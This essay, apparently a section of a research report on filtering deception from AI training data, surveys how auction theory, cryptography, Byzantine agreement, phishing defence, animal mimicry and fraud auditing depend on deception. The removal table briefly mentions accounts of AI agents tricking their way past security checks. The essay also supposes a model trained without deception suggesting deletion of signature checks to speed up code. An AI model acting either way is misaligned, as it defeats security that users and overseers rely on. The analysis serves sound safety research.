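Marginal Revolution's *Mechanism Design for Grandma* (2007) uses the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the object is worth to you can't lower the price you pay, and it might lose you the object at a price you would gladly have paid. Bidding more changes the result only when it makes you pay more than the object is worth to you. So your best bid is exactly what the object is worth to you. If bidders could not mislead anyone, the seller could ask them what the object was worth to them and charge the bidder who valued it most slightly less than that.

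Regulation has a similar problem, since a water company knows its costs better than the official who sets its prices and has an incentive to overstate them. Employment contracts deal with hidden effort, which Myerson calls moral hazard. Firms pay sales staff by commission partly because they cannot rely on staff to say truthfully how hard they worked.

### Persuasion without a lie

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who can't lie or hide anything but can choose what to investigate. In the paper's example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses the tests and witnesses, but must report the result in full.

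If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the judge acquits all 100 when there is no investigation and convicts the 30 guilty ones when the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, so she knows that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts all 60.

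The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's possible beliefs after the investigation, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her belief before it. Here, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that some investigation can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition.

The judge knows how the investigation was designed, and the prosecutor can't choose what to report afterwards. One could still call this deceptive, since 30 innocent people are convicted to the prosecutor's benefit, but the theorem can be stated without a deceiver, so its dependence on understanding deception is applied. There is a deceiver when someone can tamper with the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that sometimes publishes an honest report and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, and investors can't tell which they are reading.

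### Is all of this only about private information?

An economist might say that all of these results are about private information, not deception. Private information exists whenever one person knows something that another doesn't. No seller in Akerlof's model says anything false, and textbooks on the subject mostly discuss "asymmetric information".

The objection is right about Akerlof's algebra, but private information does much less damage when nobody can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) distinguishes models in which people can withhold information but not lie from models of cheap talk. Suppose car owners may keep quiet but cannot say or imply anything false. The owner of the best car will announce its quality, because otherwise buyers will assume it is average. Buyers will then judge the silent owners' cars by the average of those that remain, so the owner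 of the next best car speaks up too. This continues until only the owner of the worst car is silent, and buyers can infer its quality from that silence. Owners still start out knowing more than buyers, but every car is sold.

Private information can still cause problems without deception when nobody can ask for it. If the law forbids an insurer to ask about genetic tests, customers who expect to fall ill can buy more cover without misleading anyone. A seller can also keep a car's defect private by staying silent if the buyer can't tell whether the seller knows of one, since the seller may have inherited the car and never driven it. So the lemons result can be stated without a deceiver, although its most familiar cases involve one.

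| Result | Dependence | What happens if nobody can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium, supply and demand | Incidental at most | Nothing changes |
| Choosing at random, as with penalties | Applied | The calculation survives, but not its use for bluffing |
| One-bet bluffing game | Core | Tom folds to every bet |
| Market for lemons | Applied | It still fails if buyers can't ask about quality |
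| Spence's signalling | Core | Applicants say how good they are |
| Cheap talk | Core | The analyst gives the exact figure |
| Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle | Core | The halfway price works |
| Bayesian persuasion | Applied | The prosecutor still gets 60 convictions |

The economists' vocabulary might protect some of this material from a crude filter. A filter based on meaning would have more trouble with it, because Myerson's example shows exactly when a seller should lie and how much the lie is worth. It therefore explains how to deceive, even though its purpose is to make lying pointless. Without such explanations, a corpus could still describe sealed bids, medical examinations for life insurance and audits of a water company's costs, but a model trained on it would have trouble explaining why people go to that expense instead of just asking for the information.

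## Can cryptography and computer security be taught without a deceiver?

Some of cryptography and computer security can be taught without a deceiver. A cipher keeps a message secret by stopping strangers from reading it, without making them believe anything false. A digital signature, however, shows that a message came from the person named on it, which would be unnecessary if nobody ever posed as someone else. Most of cryptography deals with either secrecy or proof of who sent a message, but working systems nearly always need both.

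### A perfect cipher that doesn't protect a payment

A customer wants to tell her bank to pay someone £4,800. She and the bank share a secret key, 7315, which they will use only once. She adds the key to the amount digit by digit, dropping any tens (so 4 + 7 becomes 1), and sends 1115. The bank subtracts the key in the same way and recovers 4800.

An eavesdropper who sees 1115 learns nothing about the amount, however good her computer is. Each of the 10,000 possible amounts would produce 1115 under exactly one key, and every key is equally likely, so for any amount m

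P(m | 1115) = P(m).

Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. The argument involves no deception, so a corpus without deceivers could still include the cipher, the proof and the reason for wanting secrecy.

But the eavesdropper may also be able to change the message. If she replaces the first digit with a 6, the bank will decrypt 6115 and pay £9,800. She doesn't know what the customer wrote, only that she has moved the amount up or down by £5,000. If she is the one being paid, she gains whenever the original amount was below £5,000.

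An ordinary check digit won't stop her. The customer could add a fifth digit, the last digit of the sum of the other four, which would catch most typing errors. The eavesdropper would simply add 5 to that digit too. The bank needs a tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. For example, the customer and the bank could share two more secret numbers, a and b, chosen at random from 0 to 10,006 for each payment. The tag for amount m is the remainder when

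a × m + b

is divided by 10,007, which is a prime number. A forger who sees one amount with its tag can narrow a and b down to 10,007 possible pairs. For any other amount, each of those pairs gives a different tag, so a forged payment gets through one time in 10,007, whatever the forger tries.

"Secure" here means that the best possible forger has a small chance of success. Without forgers, the check digit would be enough and the secret numbers would be unnecessary. Authentication is therefore core-dependent, for the same reason as the clerk's phone call to the timber supplier.

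Digital signatures authenticate messages without a shared secret. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Under the standard definition of security, a forger must be unable to sign a new message even after collecting signatures on any messages they choose.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that a browser uses a digital signature to check that a website is authentic, and ciphers then protect the traffic. Without that check, a visitor could set up a perfectly encrypted connection to an impostor and send her password through it. Secrecy on the internet therefore depends on authentication. A course that considered only passive eavesdroppers would be correct, but it would not teach students enough to build a safe online shop.

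### Proofs that allow for a cheat

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described proofs that take the form of a conversation. A verifier asks questions, a prover answers them, and the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

A well-known illustration uses two balls. Vera is colour-blind, and Pete claims that one ball is red and the other green. She shows him one of them, puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide which to bring out, and asks whether it is the same ball as before. If the colours differ, Pete is right every time. If both balls are red, he can only guess, and each guess has a one-in-two chance of being right. His chance of getting through 20 rounds is

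(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

Such a proof must have two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim almost always succeeds. Soundness means that if the claim is false, then for every strategy P* a prover might use,

P(verifier accepts P*) ≤ ε,

where ε is some small number. Here ε is 2⁻ᵏ after k rounds, so Vera can make it as small as she likes.

Vera needs a coin because soundness must hold against "every strategy", including a cheat's. If Pete mistakenly thought he saw two colours, she could simply switch the balls on every second turn, and he would soon give a wrong answer. A cheat would notice the pattern and answer perfectly. So if provers could be wrong but not dishonest, the theorem would be weaker and need no randomness. Soundness is therefore core-dependent, even though a mathematician can state it without the word "cheat".

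Zero-knowledge proofs also protect the prover, because they convey only that the claim is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) uses the example of a network with a round trip that visits every point once. The obvious way to prove that such a trip exists is to show it, but this reveals much more than its existence. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, proves that if secure encryption is possible, every claim with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof.

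If Vera, the verifier, follows the rules, this is purely a matter of secrecy, and she learns only that the balls differ. But she could show Pete a third ball from her pocket, and his answer would tell her whether it was the same colour as the first one. He would think he was only proving a claim about the original two. A designer who wants the proof to reveal nothing else must therefore plan for a dishonest verifier as well as a dishonest prover.

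### Three generals and one traitor

Computers that work together have to agree on things such as an aircraft's altitude or the order of payments. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this as a problem for generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

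Three generals can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Consider what the first lieutenant hears in two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor, and tells the first that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports an order to retreat.

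In both situations, the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from the other lieutenant. The commander is loyal in the first situation, so the first lieutenant must attack. Since the first lieutenant can't tell the two situations apart, they must attack in the second as well. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must always obey the commander's order, which in the second situation is to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, so no rule can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander.

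The problem has a solution with four generals and one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the others what the commander said, and all of them follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports each. If the commander is the traitor and sends contradictory orders, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same reports and reach the same decision. In general, f traitors require at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could each play the parts of f generals and solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

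Agreement also takes a lot of messages. Four generals need 9 to cope with one traitor, and by the same method seven generals need 156 to cope with two. Signatures make agreement much easier, because the second lieutenant can't forge a signed order to retreat. Lamport and his co-authors found a solution that works for any number of traitors if messages can't be forged.

This result is applied rather than core-dependent, even though it is described in terms of traitors. The paper opens with malfunctioning components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system, which a broken component can do by accident. Before an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, according to Microsoft's page for that paper. The proof that they can't requires only that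 the faulty processor can send any message, so it is the same whether the processor is hostile or broken. A filter would probably still delete the later paper, because it uses the word "traitor" throughout and shows exactly what a traitor should say to split an army.

### Codebreaking is mostly mathematics

The oldest general method of cryptanalysis, or breaking ciphers, is to count symbols. If a cipher replaces each letter with a fixed symbol, the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War in which Von Wandersleben used up to eight symbols for E. In German, E makes up about 17% of letters, so each of eight equally used symbols would appear about 2% of the time, roughly as often as B. Deciphering the letter took trial and error and a knowledge of old German.

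None of this needs a deceiver. The eight symbols hide a pattern, which is secrecy. Some old ciphers went further and included meaningless symbols to make codebreakers look for words that weren't there, but a codebreaker can treat these as noise.

Modern cryptanalysis is even further from deception. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The model found a symmetry in the lattice, or regular grid of points, on which the scheme is built. For the smallest version, this cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the AES result was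 a modest improvement on work from 2013, and the attack remains far from practical because the attacker must first persuade someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

More serious findings followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, and they plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was already urging operators of national security systems to speed up the same change, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

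A model could find a symmetry in a lattice without the concept of forgery, but that concept is needed to explain why anyone cares. Anyone who recovers a HAWK key can sign messages in its owner's name, which matters only if someone might want to do so.

Sometimes a calculation involves no deceiver, but people do it because they suspect one. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use. The NSA had supplied the seeds, the numbers used to generate the curves, and never explained where it got them. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that cryptographers had reason to suspect a hidden weakness in the curves, because the NSA had put one in a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

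Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives a mundane explanation for the seeds, which is that they came from timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, used a separate program to confirm that an ordinary random-number generator, started with the time in 1997–98, produces them. Someone who wanted a weak curve could have tried different start times, but two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so they would have had far fewer seeds to choose from than the 2¹⁶⁰ that the format allows. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why. The search needed only computing and patience, but nobody would have offered a bounty for the answer if they hadn't thought the NSA might be deceiving them.

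The history of codebreaking involves more deception than the mathematics does. In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base there falsely report that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported in a message that AF was short of water. Codebreakers also have to hide their success, because an enemy who learns of it will change the code. In 1917, Britain wanted to show the United States a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance. Britain had intercepted the telegram on a route that carried American diplomatic traffic. It had also solved the American codebooks by late 1915, according to a talk by Daniel Larsen in the *Proceedings of Histocrypt 2026* (2026). The British obtained a second copy of the telegram in Mexico City, so it looked as if it had leaked there. Wartime deception planners also relied on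 codebreakers to check whether the enemy had believed the story.

### Old ciphers and new models

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The news agency AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

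A model trained on a deception-free corpus could probably have broken Napoleon's cipher too, at least after AI-only or lies removal, because the abilities it needed have little to do with deceit. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model worked from a blurry scan of a 1969 French Army journal and had to transcribe the marks as well as break the code. That takes image reading, French, and some familiarity with military briefings. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops, and as far as anyone knows it was true. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, attributes this kind of success to searching and testing, and Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, makes a similar point about problems whose solutions can be clearly proved or disproved.

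Full removal could still do some damage indirectly. Tomokiyo thinks the remaining ciphers are hard because AI has less relevant data for them. A filter that deleted military correspondence because it was full of spies and ruses would leave more ciphers short of data. The model would also lack the useful hypothesis that a mysterious text may be a hoax. Many cryptologists think the Beale ciphers, which supposedly lead to treasure buried in Virginia, are a hoax, and without that hypothesis the model would have no reason to stop trying to solve them.

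### Phishing and decoys

Many attacks deceive a person instead of breaking the mathematics. In phishing, an attacker sends a message posing as someone the victim trusts, usually to get a password or a payment. Security specialists call the wider practice social engineering, and it works even against well-built systems. In July 2026, the NSA and its partners warned users of the email software Zimbra about a phishing campaign supported by the Russian state.

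Defenders have to understand what the victim believes. Someone who types a password into a fake page thinks it is the real page, so a stronger password won't help. A six-digit code sent to the victim's phone gives only limited protection, because the victim will type that into the fake page too. A better defence is a security key, a small device that signs each login together with the address of the site that asked for it. If the address is wrong by a single letter, the real site will reject the signature. The designer had to know that users don't notice wrong addresses, and so made a defence that doesn't depend on them noticing.

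Defenders can also deceive attackers, for example with a honeypot, a computer that looks useful but has no legitimate users. On a real server, so few logins are hostile that most intrusion alarms are likely to be false. A honeypot should get no logins, so almost any login comes from an intruder or a badly configured program.

The same idea works for passwords. A company can store 19 fake passwords beside each real one and record which is real on another machine. A thief who steals the list and can't tell them apart has a 95% chance of trying a fake, which sets off an alarm. Both kinds of decoy are core-dependent, because they work only while the intruder believes they are real. The defender is the deceiver here, so the designers of a filter that treats deception as bad behaviour would have to decide whether to make an exception.

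### What each removal would leave

| Removal | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only | Accounts of AI agents that trick their way past security checks | Nearly everything |
| Lies | Phishing emails and copies of fake login pages | All the mathematics, and advice on phishing without the original messages |
| Methods | Accounts of how impostors and forgers work, attacks on signature schemes, designs for decoys, and probably the three generals | Ciphers, attacks that only read secrets, and rules such as "use a security key" without much explanation |
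| Full | Authentication, signatures, soundness, phishing defence and decoys | Secrecy against passive eavesdroppers, error-correcting codes, frequency analysis and number theory |

Methods removal would keep the attack on weakened AES, which reveals secrets, but might delete the attack on HAWK, which lets someone forge a signature. This would be an odd division, because the two attacks use similar mathematics. The result would depend largely on whether the filter classified attacks by their calculations or by what a criminal could do with them.

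Even removing all deception from a model's training data would probably leave a lot of code that checks signatures, because code rarely includes the reasons for what it does. A model could learn to copy those checks from thousands of programs. But if a programmer asked it to speed up a program, it might well suggest deleting the checks, because in every test with honest data the signature is valid and the program gives the same result without them.

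## How much of biology concerns deceptive signals?

Most of biology has nothing to do with deception. Photosynthesis, digestion and the copying of DNA would work the same way if no organism ever misled another. Deception matters mostly in the study of how organisms interact, including how they avoid being eaten, find mates and evade immune systems. Deceptive signals are common in these interactions, and biologists have measured how well some of them work.

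### Harmless insects that look like wasps

Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black bands but no sting. This is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species (the mimic) resembles a harmful one (the model), and predators that have learned to avoid the model avoid the mimic too. In Müllerian mimicry, two or more harmful species share a warning. Bees and wasps both sting, so a bird that avoids bees after a bad experience with a wasp is making no mistake. Both insects benefit because birds kill fewer of them when there is only one pattern to learn.

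Researchers can't use real hoverflies to test how a closer mimic of wasps would fare. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) therefore scanned flies and wasps and printed plastic insects with forms between the two. They tested these on wild great tits in a wood in Cambridge. Dishes with a printed fly on the lid held a mealworm, and dishes with a printed wasp held nothing. Flies made up 47% of the birds' early choices on the first day, about what chance would give, and 88% after three weeks.

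The researchers then added the intermediate insects, all with a mealworm underneath. The more wasp-like a dish looked, the later the birds opened it. But over 3,071 presentations, the birds learned to open even the dishes with a 75% wasp before those with a full wasp. To humans, the best of these imitations looked more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

Crude mimics may survive because predators other than birds are less discerning. Mantises and crab spiders treated an insect halfway between fly and wasp much as they treated a wasp. Wild birds also have more reason than the birds in the experiment to leave doubtful insects alone, because a real wasp might sting them, whereas a bird that opened an empty dish lost only a little time.

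Mimicry can also harm the model. Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026), in *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, offered 25 lizards an unpalatable ant and edible ants that resembled it to varying degrees. The lizards ate 1.9 times as many mimics before encountering the unpalatable ant as they did afterwards. They also ate 1.4 times as many of the unpalatable ants when these were close to the mimics, presumably because eating the mimics had weakened the warning.

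### How many mimics can one model protect?

Suppose a harmless insect is worth 1 to a bird and a toxic one costs it 4. If a share q of the insects with a certain pattern are toxic, the average gain from attacking one is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q.

The bird gains by attacking only when q is below 20%. With three mimics for each model, q is 25% and the bird should stay away, but with five, q is about 17% and it should attack. Protection therefore fails once mimics outnumber models by more than four to one. In general, if a meal gives benefit b and a mistake does harm c, each model can protect up to c/b mimics.

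This limit depends on what else the bird can eat. If it could spend the same time catching a plain fly worth 0.5, it should attack only when 1 − 5q is more than 0.5, which means q is below 10%. Each model can then protect nine mimics. The simulations in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* likewise suggest that plentiful alternative prey can greatly reduce attacks on lookalikes.

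A bird can also taste an insect before deciding whether to eat it. If a cautious nibble always reveals the poison but reduces the bird's gain by 0.3, the average gain is (1 − q) − 0.3. This is better than attacking outright when q is above 7.5%, and better than staying away when q is below 70%. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this behaviour with 4,800 mealworms in parks in China and Japan. The researchers injected some with bitter quinine and others with water, and varied the proportions from park to park. Birds tasted and abandoned the most prey when 40% or 60% were harmless mimics, which is when the shared colour was least informative.

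Field evidence from butterflies is less clear. In Singapore, some females of the swallowtail *Papilio polytes* resemble a toxic species, while the males and other females do not. Palmer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes*, cite counts of 10 to 17 swallowtails for each toxic butterfly. If only a quarter of those swallowtails had the warning pattern, there would be about 2.5 to 4.3 mimics for each toxic butterfly, a less surprising ratio. They also put out paper butterflies with live mealworms as bodies. Birds attacked 34 of 60 plain ones and 24 of 60 mimics, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An earlier trial with 1,792 motionless replicas found no clear effect.

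### Lures, cuckoos and camouflage

Predators use false signals too, which biologists call aggressive mimicry. Bolas spiders release a scent like that of female moths and catch the males that come looking for a mate. The jewelled spiders of Queensland have bright yellow or white bands that attract insects to their webs. White (2024), in *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers*, placed yellow flowers either near or far from 96 of these spiders. White's statistical model gives these average catches per hour:

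| Distance to yellow flowers | Yellow spider | White spider |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4.3 m | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Flowers attract insects, so a nearby flower helps both kinds of spider. Yellow spiders caught one extra insect per hour, which suggests that insects were mistaking them for the flowers next to them. The effect was modest, and bright colours may also attract insects that aren't looking for a flower.

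Some orchids attract male bees or wasps by smelling, and often looking, like females. The male tries to mate with the flower and carries its pollen to the next one that deceives him, so the orchid doesn't have to produce nectar. Brood parasites such as the common cuckoo lay their eggs in other species' nests, and the hosts raise the chicks. Many cuckoo eggs resemble those of the host. A host faces the same kind of decision as a bird judging whether a hoverfly is a wasp, because if it rejects odd eggs too readily, it will sometimes throw out its own.

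Camouflage is harder to classify. In background matching, an animal resembles the surface it rests on. In disruptive coloration, strong markings break up its outline. Honma, Mappes and Valkonen (2015), in *Warning coloration can be disruptive*, describe a moth whose pattern is a conspicuous warning when it sits on a plant but makes it hard to find when it feigns death and drops into the litter.

The best-known example of camouflage is the peppered moth. Dark forms became common in Britain when soot blackened the trees, then declined after 1970 as the air improved. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value of peppered moth camouflage* reports that pale artificial moths pinned to lichen-covered trees at ten unpolluted sites in southern England survived 21% better than dark ones.

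Camouflage barely meets the working definition of deception. A bird that flies past an unseen moth responds as if the bark were bare, and the moth benefits, though the bird may seem merely ignorant, like the reader whose friend hid part of the newspaper. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) distinguishes camouflage from signals that work after a predator has noticed the animal. Its examples include the birds of at least 52 species that pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from a nest.

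Caterpillars that look like twigs also deceive predators that have spotted them. In one experiment that Rubin and Kawahara describe, researchers put such caterpillars on a blank background, where they were easy to see. Chicks that had encountered real twigs approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that had not, so the caterpillars' protection came from what the chicks had learned about twigs.

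### Why aren't all signals false?

If false signals always benefited the sender, receivers would gain by ignoring every signal, and senders would soon have no reason to send any. Biologists therefore have to explain why so many signals are reliable when the sender could gain by lying.

Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable signal because it is a handicap. It makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one must be in good condition. Zahavi later argued that signals have to be wasteful to be honest. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a model in which a larger signal harms a poor-quality male more than a good one. Each male then does best with a signal that matches his quality, much as good workers in Spence's model do best by getting a diploma. Biologists widely took the model as proof of Zahavi's idea.

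Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists were wrong to take Grafen's model as support for the idea that waste makes signals honest. Males in the model invest efficiently, and nothing in it favours waste. The males signal honestly because the same signal harms a poor male more than a good one.

John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game illustrates the point. Suppose a chick is either hungry or well fed, and its parent can't tell which. Going without food lowers a hungry chick's chance of survival by 0.8 and a well-fed chick's by 0.3. Giving food lowers the parent's own chance by 0.3. Parent and chick share half their genes, so in evolutionary terms a loss to one counts as half that loss to the other.

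Feeding a hungry chick is worth ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 to the parent, which is more than the 0.3 it costs. Feeding a well-fed chick is worth only 0.15, so the parent should refuse. But food is still worth 0.3 to the well-fed chick, minus half of the parent's loss, for a net gain of 0.15. For a hungry chick, the net gain is 0.65. If begging costs every chick c, only hungry chicks will beg when

0.15 ≤ c ≤ 0.65.

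The cost only has to deter the well-fed chick, so this is weaker support for Zahavi than it appears. If begging cost a well-fed chick 0.2 and a hungry one nothing, signals would be just as honest, and no honest chick would bear any cost. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. In equilibrium, an honest signal can have any cost, and can even benefit the sender directly. There is experimental evidence that blue jays' signals stay honest at high cost and become dishonest at low cost, but this fits either view if the high cost also deters cheats.

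Signals can also be partly honest. Suppose that every chick loses only 0.1 by begging and that a third of chicks are hungry. In equilibrium, all the hungry chicks beg and so do a third of the well-fed ones, which makes 40% of the begging false. The parent then gains an average of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.3 from feeding a begging chick. This equals what it loses by feeding the chick, so it gains nothing by changing how often it gives in. It feeds two begging chicks in three, which makes a well-fed chick's average gain from begging (⅔ × 0.15) equal to its loss. The false begging works like Rosa's bluffs, because it is too rare to make parents ignore every signal.

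*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated evolution in random versions of the begging game and found that this mixture of honest and deceptive begging evolved more often than complete honesty. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), computer programs learned the game by trial and error, and most often learned to give the food without any signal. Some parents may therefore do best to feed chicks that haven't begged, but this can't explain the many species in which chicks do beg.

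### Viruses that resemble their hosts

Human cells make proteins by reading messenger RNA, which has a chemical cap at one end. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, adds a similar cap to its own RNA, and the cell makes viral proteins from that RNA. Host sugars also cover parts of the virus's spike protein and shield them from the immune system. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) classifies the cap as Batesian mimicry and the sugars as a mixture of mimicry and camouflage.

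Casey and colleagues simulated the evolution of signals in populations of toxic prey, harmless prey and predators. The toxic prey evolved a shared warning signal, harmless prey copied it, and predators stopped avoiding prey with the signal once there were too many copies. The cycle then repeated. The researchers compare this with the need to update flu vaccines as the virus changes and to add new markings to banknotes because of counterfeiters.

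The comparison with banknotes is good, since a forged note works the same way as a hoverfly's stripes. Other parts are more speculative, such as the suggestion that mimicry could affect the shape of an economic recovery. Casey and colleagues also say that a vaccine deceives the immune system, because the body responds as if a dangerous infection had begun. Calling this deception uses the word very loosely, since the response prepares the body for a real infection and only the vaccinated person benefits.

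Much of what immunologists call evasion isn't deceptive. A flu virus can escape old antibodies by mutating, without resembling anything else. A herpes virus that lies dormant in nerve cells is hiding, which is closer to secrecy than to deception. In rheumatic fever, antibodies against streptococcal bacteria also attack the heart because some bacterial and heart proteins are similar. Immunologists call this molecular mimicry too, but the damage to the heart doesn't benefit the bacteria.

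### Can there be deception without a mind?

Rubin and Kawahara, like many biologists, count misleading information as deception if it benefits the sender. The traditional philosophical definition requires the deceiver to have intentions and the deceived to have beliefs. Orchids have no intentions, and the cell machinery that reads a virus's RNA has no beliefs, so under that definition orchids and viruses deceive only figuratively.

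Evolutionary history can give "misleading" a meaning in the biologists' definition even when the organisms involved have no beliefs. Cells that translated capped RNA did well because that RNA was usually their own. When a cell translates a virus's capped RNA, it responds as if the RNA were its own, and the virus spreads as a result. This is enough to meet the working definition used here, but it doesn't imply that the virus intends to deceive.

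The word fits some receivers better than others. It seems natural for the chicks, because they had learned what twigs were and treated a caterpillar as one. For a cell, one could say instead that the virus "triggers a response that evolved for something else" without changing any prediction.

### What would survive in other words

Probably only a few per cent of biological writing depends on the idea of deception at its core, though nobody has counted. In evolutionary biology, natural selection, inheritance and the origin of species can all be explained without mentioning deception. So can the peppered moth's history, if a textbook says only that birds eat more of the moths they can see. Batesian mimicry cannot, because it consists of a harmless species benefiting from a false warning. The theory of honest signalling also depends on the idea of deception, even though it is about honesty,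 because its central question arises only if signals can be false.

Without the concept of deception, ecology could still explain food webs, population cycles and most pollination, but not cuckoos' eggs or orchids that offer no nectar. Immunology would lose less, because antibodies, immune memory, vaccination and flu mutations can all be explained without it. The main loss would be the explanation for why some pathogens carry copies of host molecules. Those copies would still appear in databases of protein sequences, which are a separate target for filtering.

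AI-only removal would delete none of this material. Neither would lies removal, which applies only to texts and not to signals such as the pattern on a moth's wing. The effect of methods removal is harder to predict. A classifier that followed the definition literally would delete a paper on orchid scent because it explains how a deception works, even though the paper would be of little use to a fraudster. A model trained on the remaining material could learn that wasps and hoverflies are both striped and that wasps sting. It would probably conclude wrongly, as birds do, that hoverflies sting too.

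## What do fraud detection, auditing and scientific method need to know about cheating?

Auditors and fraud examiners rarely see anyone cheat, so they have to infer from invoices, bank records and accounts whether somebody has tampered with them. Scientists who check published results and doctors who suspect a patient is faking are in much the same position. Many of their methods also catch honest mistakes, so a corpus without deception would lose only some of them.

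### What fraud costs

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys examiners about people who defraud their own employers. Examiners surveyed for ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) estimated that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. At that rate, the loss on the world's 2024 output of $110.98 trillion would be more than $5.5 trillion.

The 5% figure is a professional opinion rather than a count. Examiners gave the same figure in 2010, when Security Magazine (2010) reported a possible global loss of $2.9 trillion, so the rise in the estimated loss since then comes entirely from growth in the world economy. Revenue also differs from output, because it includes the price of a plank when the sawmill sells it and again as part of the price of a house.

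The survey's case data are firmer. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, each describing the largest case a fraud examiner had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000 and the average $1,457,000. But the sample includes only frauds that were detected, and only each examiner's largest, so the typical fraud may look quite different.

A separate survey, ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies* (2025), shows that estimates of fraud losses vary with who gives them. Known losses were just over 1% of revenue. Board and audit committee members put typical losses at 2%, employees at 3%, and outsiders such as consultants and auditors at 4%. The estimates may be higher than known losses because some fraud goes undetected, or because people think other companies are worse than their own.

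Most of this detection has little to do with statistics. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Examiners also look for odd behaviour, and ACFE lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign. Treating the refusal as a warning sign makes sense only if the employee might be hiding something that a stand-in would find. Some firms make holidays compulsory for the same reason, and that rule is core-dependent, like the clerk's phone call.

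### Benford's law

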